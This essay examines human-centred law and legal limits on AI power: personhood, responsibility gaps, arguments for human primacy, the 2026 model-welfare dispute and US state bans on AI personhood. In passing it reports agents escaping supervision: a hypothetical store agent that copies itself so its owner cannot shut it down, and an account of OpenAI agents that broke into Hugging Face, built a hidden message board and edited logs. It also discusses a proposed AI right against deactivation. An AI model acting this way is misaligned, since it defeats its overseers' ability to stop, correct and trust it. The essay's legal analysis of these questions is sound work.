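# Human-centred law and legal limits on AI's power over people

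## What human-centred law is, and what it means for AI to stand above people

Human-centred law treats humans as its authors, its beneficiaries and the ones ultimately held responsible under it. Nearly all law in force fits that description. Parliaments and courts consist of people, statutes deal with things people care about, and when a company breaks the law there are people who own it, run it and lose money. The description hardly needed a name because, apart from divine law, there was no other candidate for these roles.

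An AI agent is a program that takes a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it. It can conclude trades, sort benefit claims or run part of a business without anyone approving each step. One response is to insist on human primacy, the principle that legal authority rests with humans when humans and AI systems conflict. What this principle requires depends on the meaning of "authority", which in ordinary speech covers several ideas that lawyers treat separately.

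### Persons, rights, duties and powers

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems recognise two forms. A natural person is a human being, who counts as a legal person simply by being human. A juristic person is a non-human legal person that the law creates for practical ends. The standard example is a company, which can own a warehouse, sue a supplier and owe tax. Chesterman notes that Indian temples, a New Zealand river and Ecuador's whole ecosystem have also held the status.

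Some humans have also lacked legal personhood. Roman law treated slaves as property, although a slave could use the *peculium*, a fund that the master left in the slave's hands, to do business as more than the master's agent. Personhood is therefore a status that lawmakers grant, and whether they should grant it to AI is a separate debate.

If you hold a right, somebody else owes you something. A lender's right to repayment, for example, is the same legal relation as the borrower's duty to repay. A power, by contrast, is the ability to change someone else's legal position, often without their consent. A judge uses a power to grant a divorce, and a landlord uses one to end a tenancy by serving a valid notice to quit. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out this distinction in 1913, and lawyers still use it.

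The law can assign rights, duties and powers separately. A newborn, for example, can inherit a house but has practically no legal duties. When campaigners asked American courts to free two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, the courts refused on the ground that having rights requires bearing duties in return. According to Chesterman, critics replied that infants and comatose people bear no such duties but are still persons. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, at least as a description of existing law.

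For AI, the important distinction is between rights and powers. Software that sets a person's credit limit owns nothing and cannot be sued, but its output still changes how much that person can borrow. Commercial law already accommodates this. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives effect to deals made by electronic agents without treating the agents as persons. Chesterman compares an algorithm's error, which binds its user, to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer. A legislature could therefore deny AI every right and leave its practical power over people unchanged.

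### Three claims inside human primacy

In *We, the Robots?*, Chesterman (2021) describes humans as "the primary subject and object of norms" that humans also create, interpret and enforce, and invokes government of the people, by the people, for the people. This view is hard to dispute, partly because it combines several claims.

The authorship claim is that humans make the law. *Almost human* (Murray, 2021) relies heavily on this claim, arguing that law is about agency, the human capacity for free choice, and that it distils the collective agency of a society. The benefit claim is that law exists for humans, so a rule that serves no human interest has no justification. The answerability claim is that humans are answerable under the law, so when something goes wrong, there is a person whom a court can command, fine or imprison.

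Each can hold without the others. A tyrant's decrees are written by a human but may benefit almost nobody. Animal-cruelty statutes are written by humans and enforced against humans, but they exist in large part to protect animals. And software could conceivably write and update a pension code that serves pensioners better than their current one.

*Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* (Brownsword, 2024) argues that people are unhappy with how law governs them and that much of what they dislike comes from humans running it, yet they remain attached to human governance. New tools might assist officials, replace them, or reduce the need for both officials and rules through "technological management", which means arranging places, products and processes so that an unwanted act becomes difficult or impossible. For example, a car that cannot exceed the speed limit removes the need for traffic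 police to enforce it. Brownsword's one essential condition is that communities control these tools so that they do not undermine the conditions any viable group of human agents depends on. This is roughly the benefit claim with a demand for control added, and it allows a great deal of automated governing.

The separation matters because people often mistake an argument against one claim for an argument against all of them. Proof that AI drafts better statutes than legislators do would weaken the case for human authorship, but it would have no bearing on who should answer for harm. The benefit claim also doesn't establish human primacy by itself, since a well-run nursery serves its children well without giving them any authority.

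### How doctrine builds the human in

Constitutions and charters state that law belongs to the people, but law depends on humans more deeply in ordinary doctrine, where judges rarely mention this dependence.

Negligence, for example, is the part of civil law that makes careless people pay for the harm they do. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person and thereby caused the damage. In 1856 an English court, in *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks*, described the reasonable person as "guided upon those considerations which ordinarily regulate the conduct of human affairs". A court asks what an ordinary, careful person in the defendant's place would have foreseen and what precautions that person would have taken, then compares this with what the defendant did.

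Every step in judging a driver's care draws on knowledge of what people are like: how far they see, how quickly they brake and what they tend to forget. A driving system may watch all directions at once and react in milliseconds, yet miss a cyclist any child would spot. The standard of the ordinary careful driver is too lenient for a system with such fast reflexes, and it does little to explain why the system missed the cyclist. Courts can instead ask whether the manufacturer or operator took reasonable care, but the link between their conduct and the harm is less direct, which causes difficulties. Chesterman points out that negligence and vicarious liability (an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs) both presume a chain of human causation. With an autonomous system, the fault might lie in the programmer's code, the operator's oversight, the manufacturer's design or what the algorithm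 learned by itself. Where no such chain exists, there is a responsibility gap: a harm that an AI system causes and for which no person can be blamed or charged under existing law.

Criminal law assumes a human actor more explicitly. For most serious offences, the prosecution must prove both a guilty act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Depending on the offence, a guilty mind means intention, knowledge or recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk). Someone who takes the wrong umbrella by mistake is not a thief. An AI trading agent might discover that it can move a price by placing orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts. A human trader who did this on purpose would commit a crime in many countries. But if the agent's owner neither knew of nor suspected the tactic, the prosecutor can show a guilty act but no guilty mind. *The algorithm of humanity*, a column in the newspaper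 The Goan, also points out that there can be harm without a culpable mind.

Courts once faced a similar problem with companies, and got around it by attributing the state of mind of senior people to the company. This works because a company has senior people whose state of mind can be attributed to it.

Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. A court therefore doesn't have to explain what went on inside the machine, but it still needs a producer to hold liable.

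German scholars have examined this dependence most directly for private law, which covers contracts, property and civil wrongs between private parties. *SP 1*, a project outline from a University of Münster research group, lists what private law looks to: people's will, autonomy, responsibility, knowledge and fault. *WP 2*, another outline from the university, distinguishes two senses in which private law is anthropocentric. Epistemic anthropocentrism is the fact that humans make law within the limits of human cognition and language. Normative anthropocentrism is the position that humans have a special moral status in private law that animals, nature and AI systems lack. Only the normative kind is a commitment people can argue about, since no legislature can repeal the limits of human cognition and language.

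Two members of the group, Arnold and Kirchhefer-Lauber (2024), conclude in *Rechtlicher Anthropozentrismus und Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Legal anthropocentrism and artificial intelligence") that the human-centredness of private law does not rule out giving AI some legal capacity, perhaps a partial one. Whether to do so, and on what conditions, is for them a question of regulatory prudence. They also hold that the core principles of private law, and liability for fault in particular, are based on human agency and cannot apply directly to AI.

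These two positions are more compatible than they first appear. A legislature can confer a status by statute, but that would not give the machine a will for contract law to interpret or a carelessness for tort law to condemn, so any grant of capacity would need new rules of fault. Most private lawyers have not gone that far. The project summary published by the DFG, Germany's research funder, describes a tendency to handle AI problems in contract and tort with traditional human-oriented instruments, although a growing number of scholars are trying out new concepts. Arnold and Kirchhefer-Lauber regard the whole argument as fundamentally political and read it through Hannah Arendt and Jacques Rancière. They seem right about the normative question, since legal doctrine cannot settle whom a parliament should grant legal status.

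### Autonomy, and how much of it there is

Autonomy here means an AI system's capacity to pursue goals over time without a human approving each step. It comes in degrees and does not imply consciousness or free will. Having this capacity is different from being permitted to use it, since a firm may check every action of a highly capable agent or let a poor one run unsupervised for days.

The usual measure of the tasks AI can complete is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. It measures how difficult the work is, not how long the system runs. In January 2026, the best model in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a wide margin of error. By November, the leading models'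 horizon was about a human work week and doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Results are lower on messier work. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at 80% reliability, estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times the horizon OpenAI observes internally. So agents can now do days' worth of well-specified, checkable work unsupervised, with a substantial chance of failure, but much less when the work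 requires judgment.

### Four ways AI could stand above people

"Standing above" people has no settled legal meaning. The classification below, which does not come from any statute or scholar, groups the ways AI might stand above people by the kind of legal limit that would address each.

**AI holds rights enforceable against people.** A software agent owns a block of flats in its own name and sues a tenant for arrears. The tenant owes a duty to a machine, and a court will enforce it. The legal remedy is a status restriction, a rule that denies AI a legal position such as personhood, ownership, a licence or an office. On its own, this is perhaps the least alarming case, because companies already sue tenants. The difference is that no human owner or director could decide to drop the claim.

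**AI makes binding decisions about people, with no human appeal.** A benefits agency's system stops a disabled man's payments, he objects, and the same system rejects the objection. The AI is exercising a power, in Hohfeld's sense, that the agency has let it use. It owns nothing and has no rights, so a status restriction aimed at personhood would not address the problem. The appropriate limit is a rule that reserves the decision, or at least the appeal, for a human. A weaker alternative is a supervision duty, a legal duty on a person or firm to oversee, manage or review what an AI system does, which statutes often call human oversight. Either can fail through automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. For example, an official who confirms every refusal in ten seconds does not give the man a real appeal.

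**People cannot stop or change the system.** A shopkeeper uses an AI agent to run an online store. It rents server space under several accounts, and when she shuts down one copy, the others carry on trading. No court or ministry gave the agent any authority, and in law it remains her tool, but in practice it stands above her because she cannot stop it. A controllability requirement addresses this by requiring that AI systems be built and run so that humans can stop, correct or withdraw them. It must apply before a system goes into use, since a court order against the shopkeeper achieves nothing once she has lost control. Loss of control is a greater worry with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Chesterman observes that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's ability to compel obedience, and doubts that a kill switch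 would work on a machine able to anticipate its use.

**AI writes or enforces the rules people live under.** A city could let a model revise its parking code every night and issue fines every morning, while the council approves the changes in bulk without reading them. Even if drivers can appeal their fines to a human and the mayor can switch the model off, nobody in the city has decided what the rules should be. *Superintelligence and Law*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, considers this failure of authorship on a larger scale. A legal limit that addresses it would reserve lawmaking and enforcement offices for humans, and would need to require them to decide on the rules as well as sign them. Brownsword's technological management makes the boundary of this limit hard to draw, because a model that controls parking by raising bollards instead of issuing fines leaves the council no text to vote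 on.

Liability rules, rather than any of these limits, determine who pays when an AI system does harm, and they serve the answerability claim in all four cases. The benefits agency, for example, could give the disabled man a prompt and careful human appeal, restore his payments, and still owe him compensation for the weeks he spent without money.

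## Arguments for and against keeping humans above AI in law

All of these limits presuppose that humans should have final authority over AI, but existing law offers little argument for that. Tzimas (2025), in *Legal anthropocentrism at crossroads*, finds the idea assumed but not justified in the human rights treaties. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives rights to every member of the "human family" without defining the term, and the European Convention and the African Charter don't define a human either. Lawyers have not needed a definition because humans are easy to recognise.

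Tzimas calls this arrangement legal anthropocentrism. It separates humans sharply from everything else and ranks them as the dominant species, although it allows animals or nature to be subjects of law. It also relies on the presumption that humans are the most intelligent beings, and so the only ones able to make and interpret laws. That presumption is a poor basis for human primacy because it would equally justify ranking a more intelligent machine above humans. Keeping humans above AI needs reasons that would still hold if AI outperformed people at everything, and there are five main candidates.

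### Legitimacy

1. A rule legitimately binds people only if its authors share the life that the rule governs.
2. AI systems do not share human life. They don't grow old, rent a flat or fear prison.
3. So rules authored by AI systems do not legitimately bind people.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the rules. Even if software wrote an excellent rent law, tenants would still be living under a rule written by something that will never need housing.

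But people have long lived under rules made by lawmakers unlike them. Rich legislators set benefit rates, all-male parliaments wrote marriage law, and Americans obey constitutional clauses whose drafters died two centuries ago. The philosopher Joseph Raz's test of legitimacy doesn't require lawmakers to live like the people they govern. He held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than they would by deciding for themselves. By this test, if software wrote safer building codes, builders would have the same reason to follow it as they now have to follow engineers.

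All-male parliaments are a poor example for the critic, because the women they governed objected to exactly this lack of shared life and demanded the vote. The long-dead drafters of the US Constitution bind Americans only as long as living Americans choose not to amend it. Raz himself made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and the terms on which a community lives together are plausibly such a matter. These replies support a weaker premise than the original one, that the people who live under a rule must be able to make and unmake it. Under this premise, AI could draft any number of laws, provided that a human parliament read the drafts and could reject them.

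### Accountability

Law influences conduct partly by threatening consequences, and a threat works only on someone who has something they want to keep. An AI system has no liberty, savings or reputation that it is known to care about. If authority over people should go only to those the law can influence in this way, AI should not have it.

In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier applies this reasoning to speech, observing that American free-speech law assumes a speaker whom others can persuade, shame or jail. In 2017, a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of manslaughter for urging her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself. A prosecutor can't put a chatbot on trial for similar messages, and nobody at the company that built it wrote, read or chose the words.

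Companies are a counterexample, because they cannot be imprisoned either, yet courts fine them with tolerable results. An AI system with a bank account could also pay a fine, and a court could order its retraining or deletion, which it cannot do to a human offender. Kiškis (2023), in *Legal framework for the coexistence of humans and conscious AI*, expects AI persons that cause harm to face consequences of this kind, including limits on their freedom.

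A fine can deter a company because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. A fine on an ownerless AI system would change its behaviour only if its developers had trained it to avoid losing money. Retraining or deleting a faulty system protects people from further harm, but it doesn't deter anyone. This could change if engineers built agents that reliably responded to the prospect of a penalty.

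The argument holds for now, but it does not establish human primacy. It shows only that some person must answer for a decision, and people can answer for decisions they did not make, as employers do for their staff.

### Dignity

In 2018 the European Commission set up an expert group on AI, whose ethics guidelines informed the EU's AI Act. The group stated that humans enjoy "a unique and inalienable moral status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life (quoted in Krištofík, 2026, *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*).

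According to the dignity argument, a person with dignity can give reasons and demand them, and others ought to treat her accordingly. A machine that converts her file into a score treats her only as material for calculation. When the stakes are high, as in a prison sentence or the custody of a child, this is an affront even if the outcome is correct, so humans should make such decisions.

But bureaucracies were treating people as files long before computers. An official who rejects an asylum claim in four minutes, using a template, treats the claimant as an object. A well-designed AI system might take her testimony in her own language, give detailed reasons and reconsider when she produces new evidence. This suggests that dignity depends on the procedure rather than on whether the decision-maker is human.

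A defender can reply that a human official can at least see the claimant as someone like himself and make an exception for that reason. Many officials never do, but the claimant can reproach one who doesn't, whereas reproaching software is pointless. This argument is only partly convincing, because it makes a good case for a human hearing when someone's liberty or family is at stake, but almost none for having a human clerk issue parking permits. It also assumes that software cannot recognise a person as a person, which nobody can yet prove.

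### Irreversibility

People can always grant AI legal power later, but they may be unable to take it back once AI holds it. They will probably also know more later about whether granting it is safe. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open when one option may be irreversible and better information is expected. So lawmakers should wait, unless the disadvantages of waiting are very large.

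A grant of legal authority to AI could become permanent, even though a parliament can normally repeal what it enacts. Suppose a country makes AI systems its judges, with final authority. Thirty years later, hardly any living lawyer has tried a case, and the AI judges would themselves rule on whether a bill to remove them was constitutional. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has a similar worry about how companies train their models, and argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) that the public debate cannot wait until such systems are an integral part of society.

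Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. AI judges would bring 10 units of benefit over the next ten years by clearing the backlog of cases, so waiting ten years means losing those 10 units. If the grant is safe, it brings another 90 units after that. If it is dangerous, which has probability *p*, the country suffers a permanent loss of 200 units.

| Choice | If the grant is safe | If the grant is dangerous |
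|---|---|---|
| Grant now | 10 + 90 = 100 | 10 − 200 = −190 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 90 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then grant | 90 | −200 |
| Never grant | 0 | 0 |

If waiting reveals the truth, a parliament that waits ten years gives up 10 units for certain and avoids an expected loss of 200*p*, where *p* is the probability of disaster. Waiting is better when 200*p* is greater than 10, that is, when *p* is above 5%.

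Suppose the parliament learns nothing by waiting. After ten years it faces the same decision with the same *p*, and it has lost 10 units. Waiting and then granting is therefore worse than granting now, however large the risk. That leaves a choice between granting now and never granting, and granting now is better as long as *p* is below about 34% (where 100 − 290*p* = 0). When *p* is between 5% and 34%, the case for delay therefore depends entirely on the parliament learning something while it waits.

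Suppose waiting has only an even chance of revealing the truth, and the parliament goes ahead if it learns nothing. The threshold then doubles to 10%. If the chance is one in five, the threshold is 25%. This argument therefore gives little support to a moratorium during which nobody runs any trials.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Litigants die waiting for judgment, and if some AI systems have interests that matter morally, the wrongs done to them in the meantime count too. If waiting does 40 units of harm instead of 10, *p* has to exceed 20% before waiting is the better choice. Nobody knows *p*, so people who disagree about AI risk will use different values for it and get different answers from the same formula.

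Part of the reply is that lawmakers have more options than the table shows. A two-year trial of AI judges in small claims, with appeal to a human, would provide information and much of the benefit at little risk. Attaching a working off-switch to the grant would also reduce the loss of 200. With these additions, this seems the strongest of the five arguments, since it requires no view about machine minds or whose life matters more. But it supports only caution under uncertainty, so it would no longer count against a particular grant if good evidence showed that grant was safe.

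### Concentration

1. An AI system depends on training, instructions and computing power that its operator supplies.
2. The operator can therefore influence how the system uses any legal power it holds.
3. A small number of companies operate the most capable systems.
4. So legal power given to AI would in practice belong largely to those companies, without the duties they would bear if they held it openly.

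Schneier's evidence for this is how AI companies describe their products in court. A fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a constitutional right to receive, and that the chatbot was a service not subject to product-liability law. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. Elon Musk's xAI told a court in Colorado that the output of its chatbot Grok is protected speech. When Grok praised Hitler, the company attributed the posts to a code update independent of the model. Schneier concludes that the industry wants chatbot output to count as human speech when companies claim rights, and as the machine's own doing when someone assigns blame. Companies that argue this way would have good reason to welcome AI systems with legal powers of their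 own.

This argument is in tension with the fear of losing control. AI power is corporate power, and so still held by humans, only if operators can steer their systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an experiment broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Schneier notes that nobody at OpenAI had explicitly chosen this. However, a legislator doesn't need to know in advance whether operators will be able to steer their systems, because it is bad to give public power either to a few firms or to something nobody controls.

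The remedies are harder to reconcile. Kiškis suggests that AI systems with some freedom of their own could resist malicious operators. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has moved slightly in this direction. According to *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic invites Claude, in the document that shapes its behaviour, to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help even Anthropic itself. Suleyman objects that the term is loaded. A system that can refuse its owner is harder to abuse but also harder to control, so lawmakers may have to accept more of one danger to reduce the other.

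### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

The main moral argument against human primacy resembles the argument against disregarding animals. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. That status presumably depends on some capacity, such as the capacity to suffer, rather than on species membership. Some AI system may have the relevant capacity, now or in future. If one does, a law that always put humans first would disregard that system's interests for an irrelevant reason, which is what people ordinarily mean by prejudice.

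Much depends on whether AI could have such a capacity. In *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, Berg (2025) argues that we can no longer reasonably dismiss the possibility that the most advanced systems are conscious. Suleyman sees no evidence that they are, and thinks consciousness probably arises only in living things. He points out that language models have no body to keep alive and so lack the drives from which feelings seem to have evolved.

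A defender of human primacy can stay neutral on whether AI systems have interests that count, because having such interests is different from having authority. Children have full moral status but cannot sit in parliament. A legislature could forbid the pointless mistreatment of AI systems while reserving every public office for humans. If AI systems' interests did count, the accountability, irreversibility and concentration arguments would still apply, since none of them depends on humans mattering more. The dignity argument would be harder to defend, at least in the expert group's version, which gives humans a *unique* status.

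The comparison with children is limited, though, because children grow up and get the vote. Kiškis sees no convincing reason to rank AI below humans once it is capable of moral reasoning. If an AI system were conscious, reasonable and demonstrably trustworthy, excluding it permanently would start to look like the exclusions that democracies are now ashamed of. Human primacy is easier to defend as a rule for present conditions than as a permanent one.

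### The 2026 dispute over model welfare

Two companies were on opposite sides of this question for much of 2026. In January, Anthropic published what it calls Claude's constitution, the document that Constantin describes. In it, the company writes, "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being with moral status, and treats the possibility as serious enough to warrant caution. Anthropic calls its work on the subject model welfare. In February, it conducted a "retirement interview" with an older model, Claude Opus 3, and set up a blog for it after the model expressed a wish to keep sharing its musings.

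In his essay of 16 September, Suleyman argues against all this. He first objects that the reasoning is circular, because Anthropic trains Claude on a text about its uncertain moral status, Claude repeats the uncertainty, and people then take the repetition as a sign of an inner life. He also accuses Anthropic of teaching Claude to imitate human traits, so that it appears to have a self with desires and a well-being to protect. He thinks consciousness is very likely biological. His largest concern, however, is control. He argues that people may already struggle to control something more capable than themselves, and that controlling something that believes it has rights "may well be impossible".

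In October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, in force from 12 November. Elgan's scornful commentary *Is AI conscious?* (2026) quotes the ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" and the exemptions for ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and testing. In early December, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reported that Suleyman had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous".

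Suleyman is right about the circularity, but it also undermines his own confidence. A model trained to deny having feelings would deny them, so a model's statements about itself are poor evidence of whether it has feelings. That leaves the matter uncertain, which is roughly what Anthropic wrote. Suleyman concedes that the science of consciousness is not settled, yet his essay opens by stating flatly that AIs are not conscious.

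The control argument doesn't depend on consciousness, since an AI's mistaken belief that it has rights could be as disruptive as a correct one. Suleyman's main illustration is the break-in at Hugging Face. By his account, about 1,200 agents, told only to maximise a benchmark score, built a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and edited their logs to hide their activity. He then asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unfairly imprisoned. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape supervision, but by his account these agents had no such belief, so it doesn't show whether believing in their own rights would make escape more likely. Developers could test this by training otherwise similar models with and without material that encourages the belief.

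The two sides are closer on the law than their tone suggests. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness. Suleyman also calls consciousness the foundation of our ethical, legal and political systems, so he accepts the moral premise of the prejudice argument but disputes the facts. Anthropic's ban is a term of use for its customers. It protects Claude from some treatment but gives it no authority over anyone. Commercial interests also complicate the dispute, since Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic and, as Constantin reports, Suleyman said in June that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic for its models.

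### Who the "human" in human-centric law is

Krištofík objects to the EU's "human-centric" approach to AI. He is a posthumanist in the sense that he questions the sharp division between humans and everything else on which Western law relies. His objection doesn't depend on machine consciousness or AI personhood, both of which he sets aside. The AI Act uses the phrase "human-centric" in its first article without defining it, and the expert group's guidelines treat human primacy as needing no justification. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, a former member of the group, has called the approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true".

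Krištofík argues that the undefined human is in practice a rational, self-determining owner of property, and that this picture overlooks people who don't fit it. He borrows an example from the debate on autonomous weapons, where demands for "meaningful human control" focus on the drone's operator and neglect the people living under the drone. He also thinks that the AI Act's requirement of human oversight assumes a person capable of meaningful control, which the opacity of machine learning makes almost impossible to achieve.

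He instead proposes an "ontocentric" approach, drawn partly from Floridi, which gives inherent value to everything that exists as part of a shared world of information. The law would keep human dignity and fundamental rights but treat people and machines as parts of one network. Oversight would mean transparency duties for developers, continuous monitoring, and an understanding of the system spread among everyone involved in using it, rather than one official approving each output. To support this, he cites a study of AI in courts, which he reads as finding that accountability improves when judges fully integrate AI into their work.

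The complaint about who counts as human is fair, but it supports including more humans, which human-centred law can do. The proposals on oversight are also sensible, and a lawyer could adopt all of them without the accompanying metaphysics. The metaphysics is harder to defend when interests conflict. If shutting down a hospital's AI system would protect its patients, a doctrine that gives patients and system equal inherent value does not explain why the patients should come first. Human primacy does explain this, though crudely, and Krištofík needs some equivalent to preserve the human values he wants to keep.

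### Addressing the law to the AI itself

Barna Miskolczi, a Hungarian prosecutor who led the drafting of his country's criminal code, raises a more practical objection in *Human futures in the age of Artificial General Intelligence*. He points out that existing rules on AI are all directed at people, restricting what developers build and what users do. People are curious, greedy and fond of power, so some will disobey. States also disagree about values. The EU bans subliminal manipulation by AI, while China bans generative AI practices that contradict the socialist system. Miskolczi concedes that such rules may work for AI that is narrow or has little autonomy, but he argues that there is no adequate solution for highly autonomous AI.

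He therefore thinks the law should be addressed to the AI itself. He argues that because highly autonomous systems learn from data and experience, people should educate them by good example and persuasion, and recognise them as partners, perhaps as legal persons. His evidence is that hackers already use empathy and cunning to get advanced models to do what they want where tampering with code fails.

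That evidence also supports the other side, because if good people can persuade a system, criminals can too. The claim about human weakness would also count against laws that nobody considers useless, such as those against fraud, which people break every day. The same greedy developers would also be in charge of the AI's education. Claude's constitution is already the kind of text Miskolczi wants, since Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude and trains the model on it. But a private company chose what it contains, so the concentration problem applies here too.

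His underlying idea doesn't require the partnership. A legislature could require developers to train agents to obey the law and still hold those developers liable when the agents break it. Rules for agents would then supplement rules for people, and nobody would have to give up authority.

### Coexistence on the basis of mutual freedom

Kiškis goes furthest in rejecting human supremacy. He assumes that conscious, fully autonomous AI is coming and that it will want to be free. He argues that prohibitions won't prevent this, just as they have never prevented war or crime, and that a legal order built to preserve human supremacy would fail and leave people unprepared. He would replace it with "sustainable coexistence", in which humans and AI systems respect each other's freedom and accept limits for each other's sake. He lists nine rights for AI systems from existing proposals, including rights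 to own property, to improve oneself and not to be arbitrarily deactivated.

Much of this follows only if the opening assumption, which Kiškis openly presents as a premise, is true. Even if it is, the argument from failed prohibitions is weak. Kiškis admits that enforcement would be the "Achilles heel" of any framework for AI, tolerant or prohibitive, so a treaty of mutual freedom would be no easier to uphold than a ban.

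Unequal power is a more serious difficulty. David Hume argued in 1751 that humans would owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to rational creatures too weak to resist them, because justice depends on each side being able to make the other feel its resentment. Even for those who reject this as ethics, it has force as a prediction. Agreements to respect each other's freedom tend to last when both parties can enforce them, and humans would be weaker than a superintelligence. Kiškis himself asks whether equality is possible between people and an AI of godlike ability. He hopes that true intelligence may come with an innate knowledge of right and wrong. If that hope is mistaken, a right against "arbitrary" deactivation could take away people's main means of correcting the error, depending on how that word is interpreted.

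## Denying AI the status of a legal person

Lawmakers who don't want AI systems to hold rights against people can legislate that no AI system is a legal person. Idaho did this in 2022, and three more American states have since passed similar laws. The European Parliament once suggested the opposite.

### The American statutes

The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". It also preserves the status of towns, companies and other entities that state law recognised before July 2022.

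That exception fixes a drafting mistake, which *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts from the hearing record. The bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had first proposed denying personhood to "animals", which would have included humans, and to inanimate objects, which arguably include companies. She told a committee that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for anything nonhuman, and called the bill "proactive". As examples of the danger, she cited an orangutan in Florida and a planned Texas brothel that, she said, was going to give its robots workers' rights. AI was a minor item in the bill, which was about animals and nature. The farming industry had brought Nichols the issue because it feared personhood for livestock.

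Utah's 2024 statute has a similar history. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, was worried about environmentalists using personhood as a "weapon". Under the statute, public bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, plants, bodies of water, weather or astronomical objects.

North Dakota usually appears in lists of states with a ban, but Liebman doesn't count it. The original 2023 bill would have denied AI personhood "or any right personhood entails". Legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes.

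Tennessee's law of April 2026 also relies on a definition, but it is specifically about AI. According to a summary by FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker, the law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code. The sponsors' announcement, the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office. The House passed the bill by 93 votes to 2.

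| State | Measure | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Ban covering AI, animals, nature and objects | In force since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Definition of "person" | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Ban on public bodies granting or recognising personhood | Enacted 2024, under challenge in court |
| Tennessee | Definition that excludes AI and machines | Enacted April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Ban on AI personhood | Passed the House, then failed |
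| Missouri | Bills to bar personhood and declare AI "non-sentient" | Stalled |
| Ohio | Bill declaring that AI is not conscious | Not passed by November |
| South Carolina, Washington | Bills with Utah's list of excluded entities | Pending in June |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states with laws or bills denying AI legal personhood. Oklahoma's House passed its ban 94 to 2 in March, and a Senate committee had approved it by April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). By June the sponsor, Cody Maynard, was talking about writing new versions of his AI bills, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In Missouri, Joe Nicola told The Daily Signal in *SCOOP* that two fellow Republicans had held up his bill because they feared losing almost $90 million in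 federal broadband money under President Trump's order against state AI rules. In *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) expected no AI legislation in Ohio before the December deadline. Federal pressure on the states was the obstacle in Missouri and apparently in Oklahoma, and hardly any legislator seems to have voted out of sympathy for AI.

### What a ban blocks and what it leaves alone

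Under a ban, software cannot own a flat, be a party to a lease, inherit, or sue. Idaho put its rule in the chapter of its code on the parties to civil actions, so the most immediate effect is on who can appear in court. The rule mainly binds judges and officials. A legislature can repeal it by an ordinary majority, so the essay in The Regulatory Review overstates when it says these laws close the question permanently.

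The number of individual rights that a ban on AI personhood blocks depends on what "personhood" means, and Liebman describes two theories. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of features, such as having fundamental rights and being liable for harm, and something can have a few of them without being a person. If an Idaho agency let an AI delivery agent hold a small deposit in its own name to pay for damage, the agency would have broken the law on the orthodox theory, because the deposit makes the agent a person, but not on the bundle theory, because one right is not enough. The phrase that North Dakota's legislators deleted would have settled this, because it covered each right separately.

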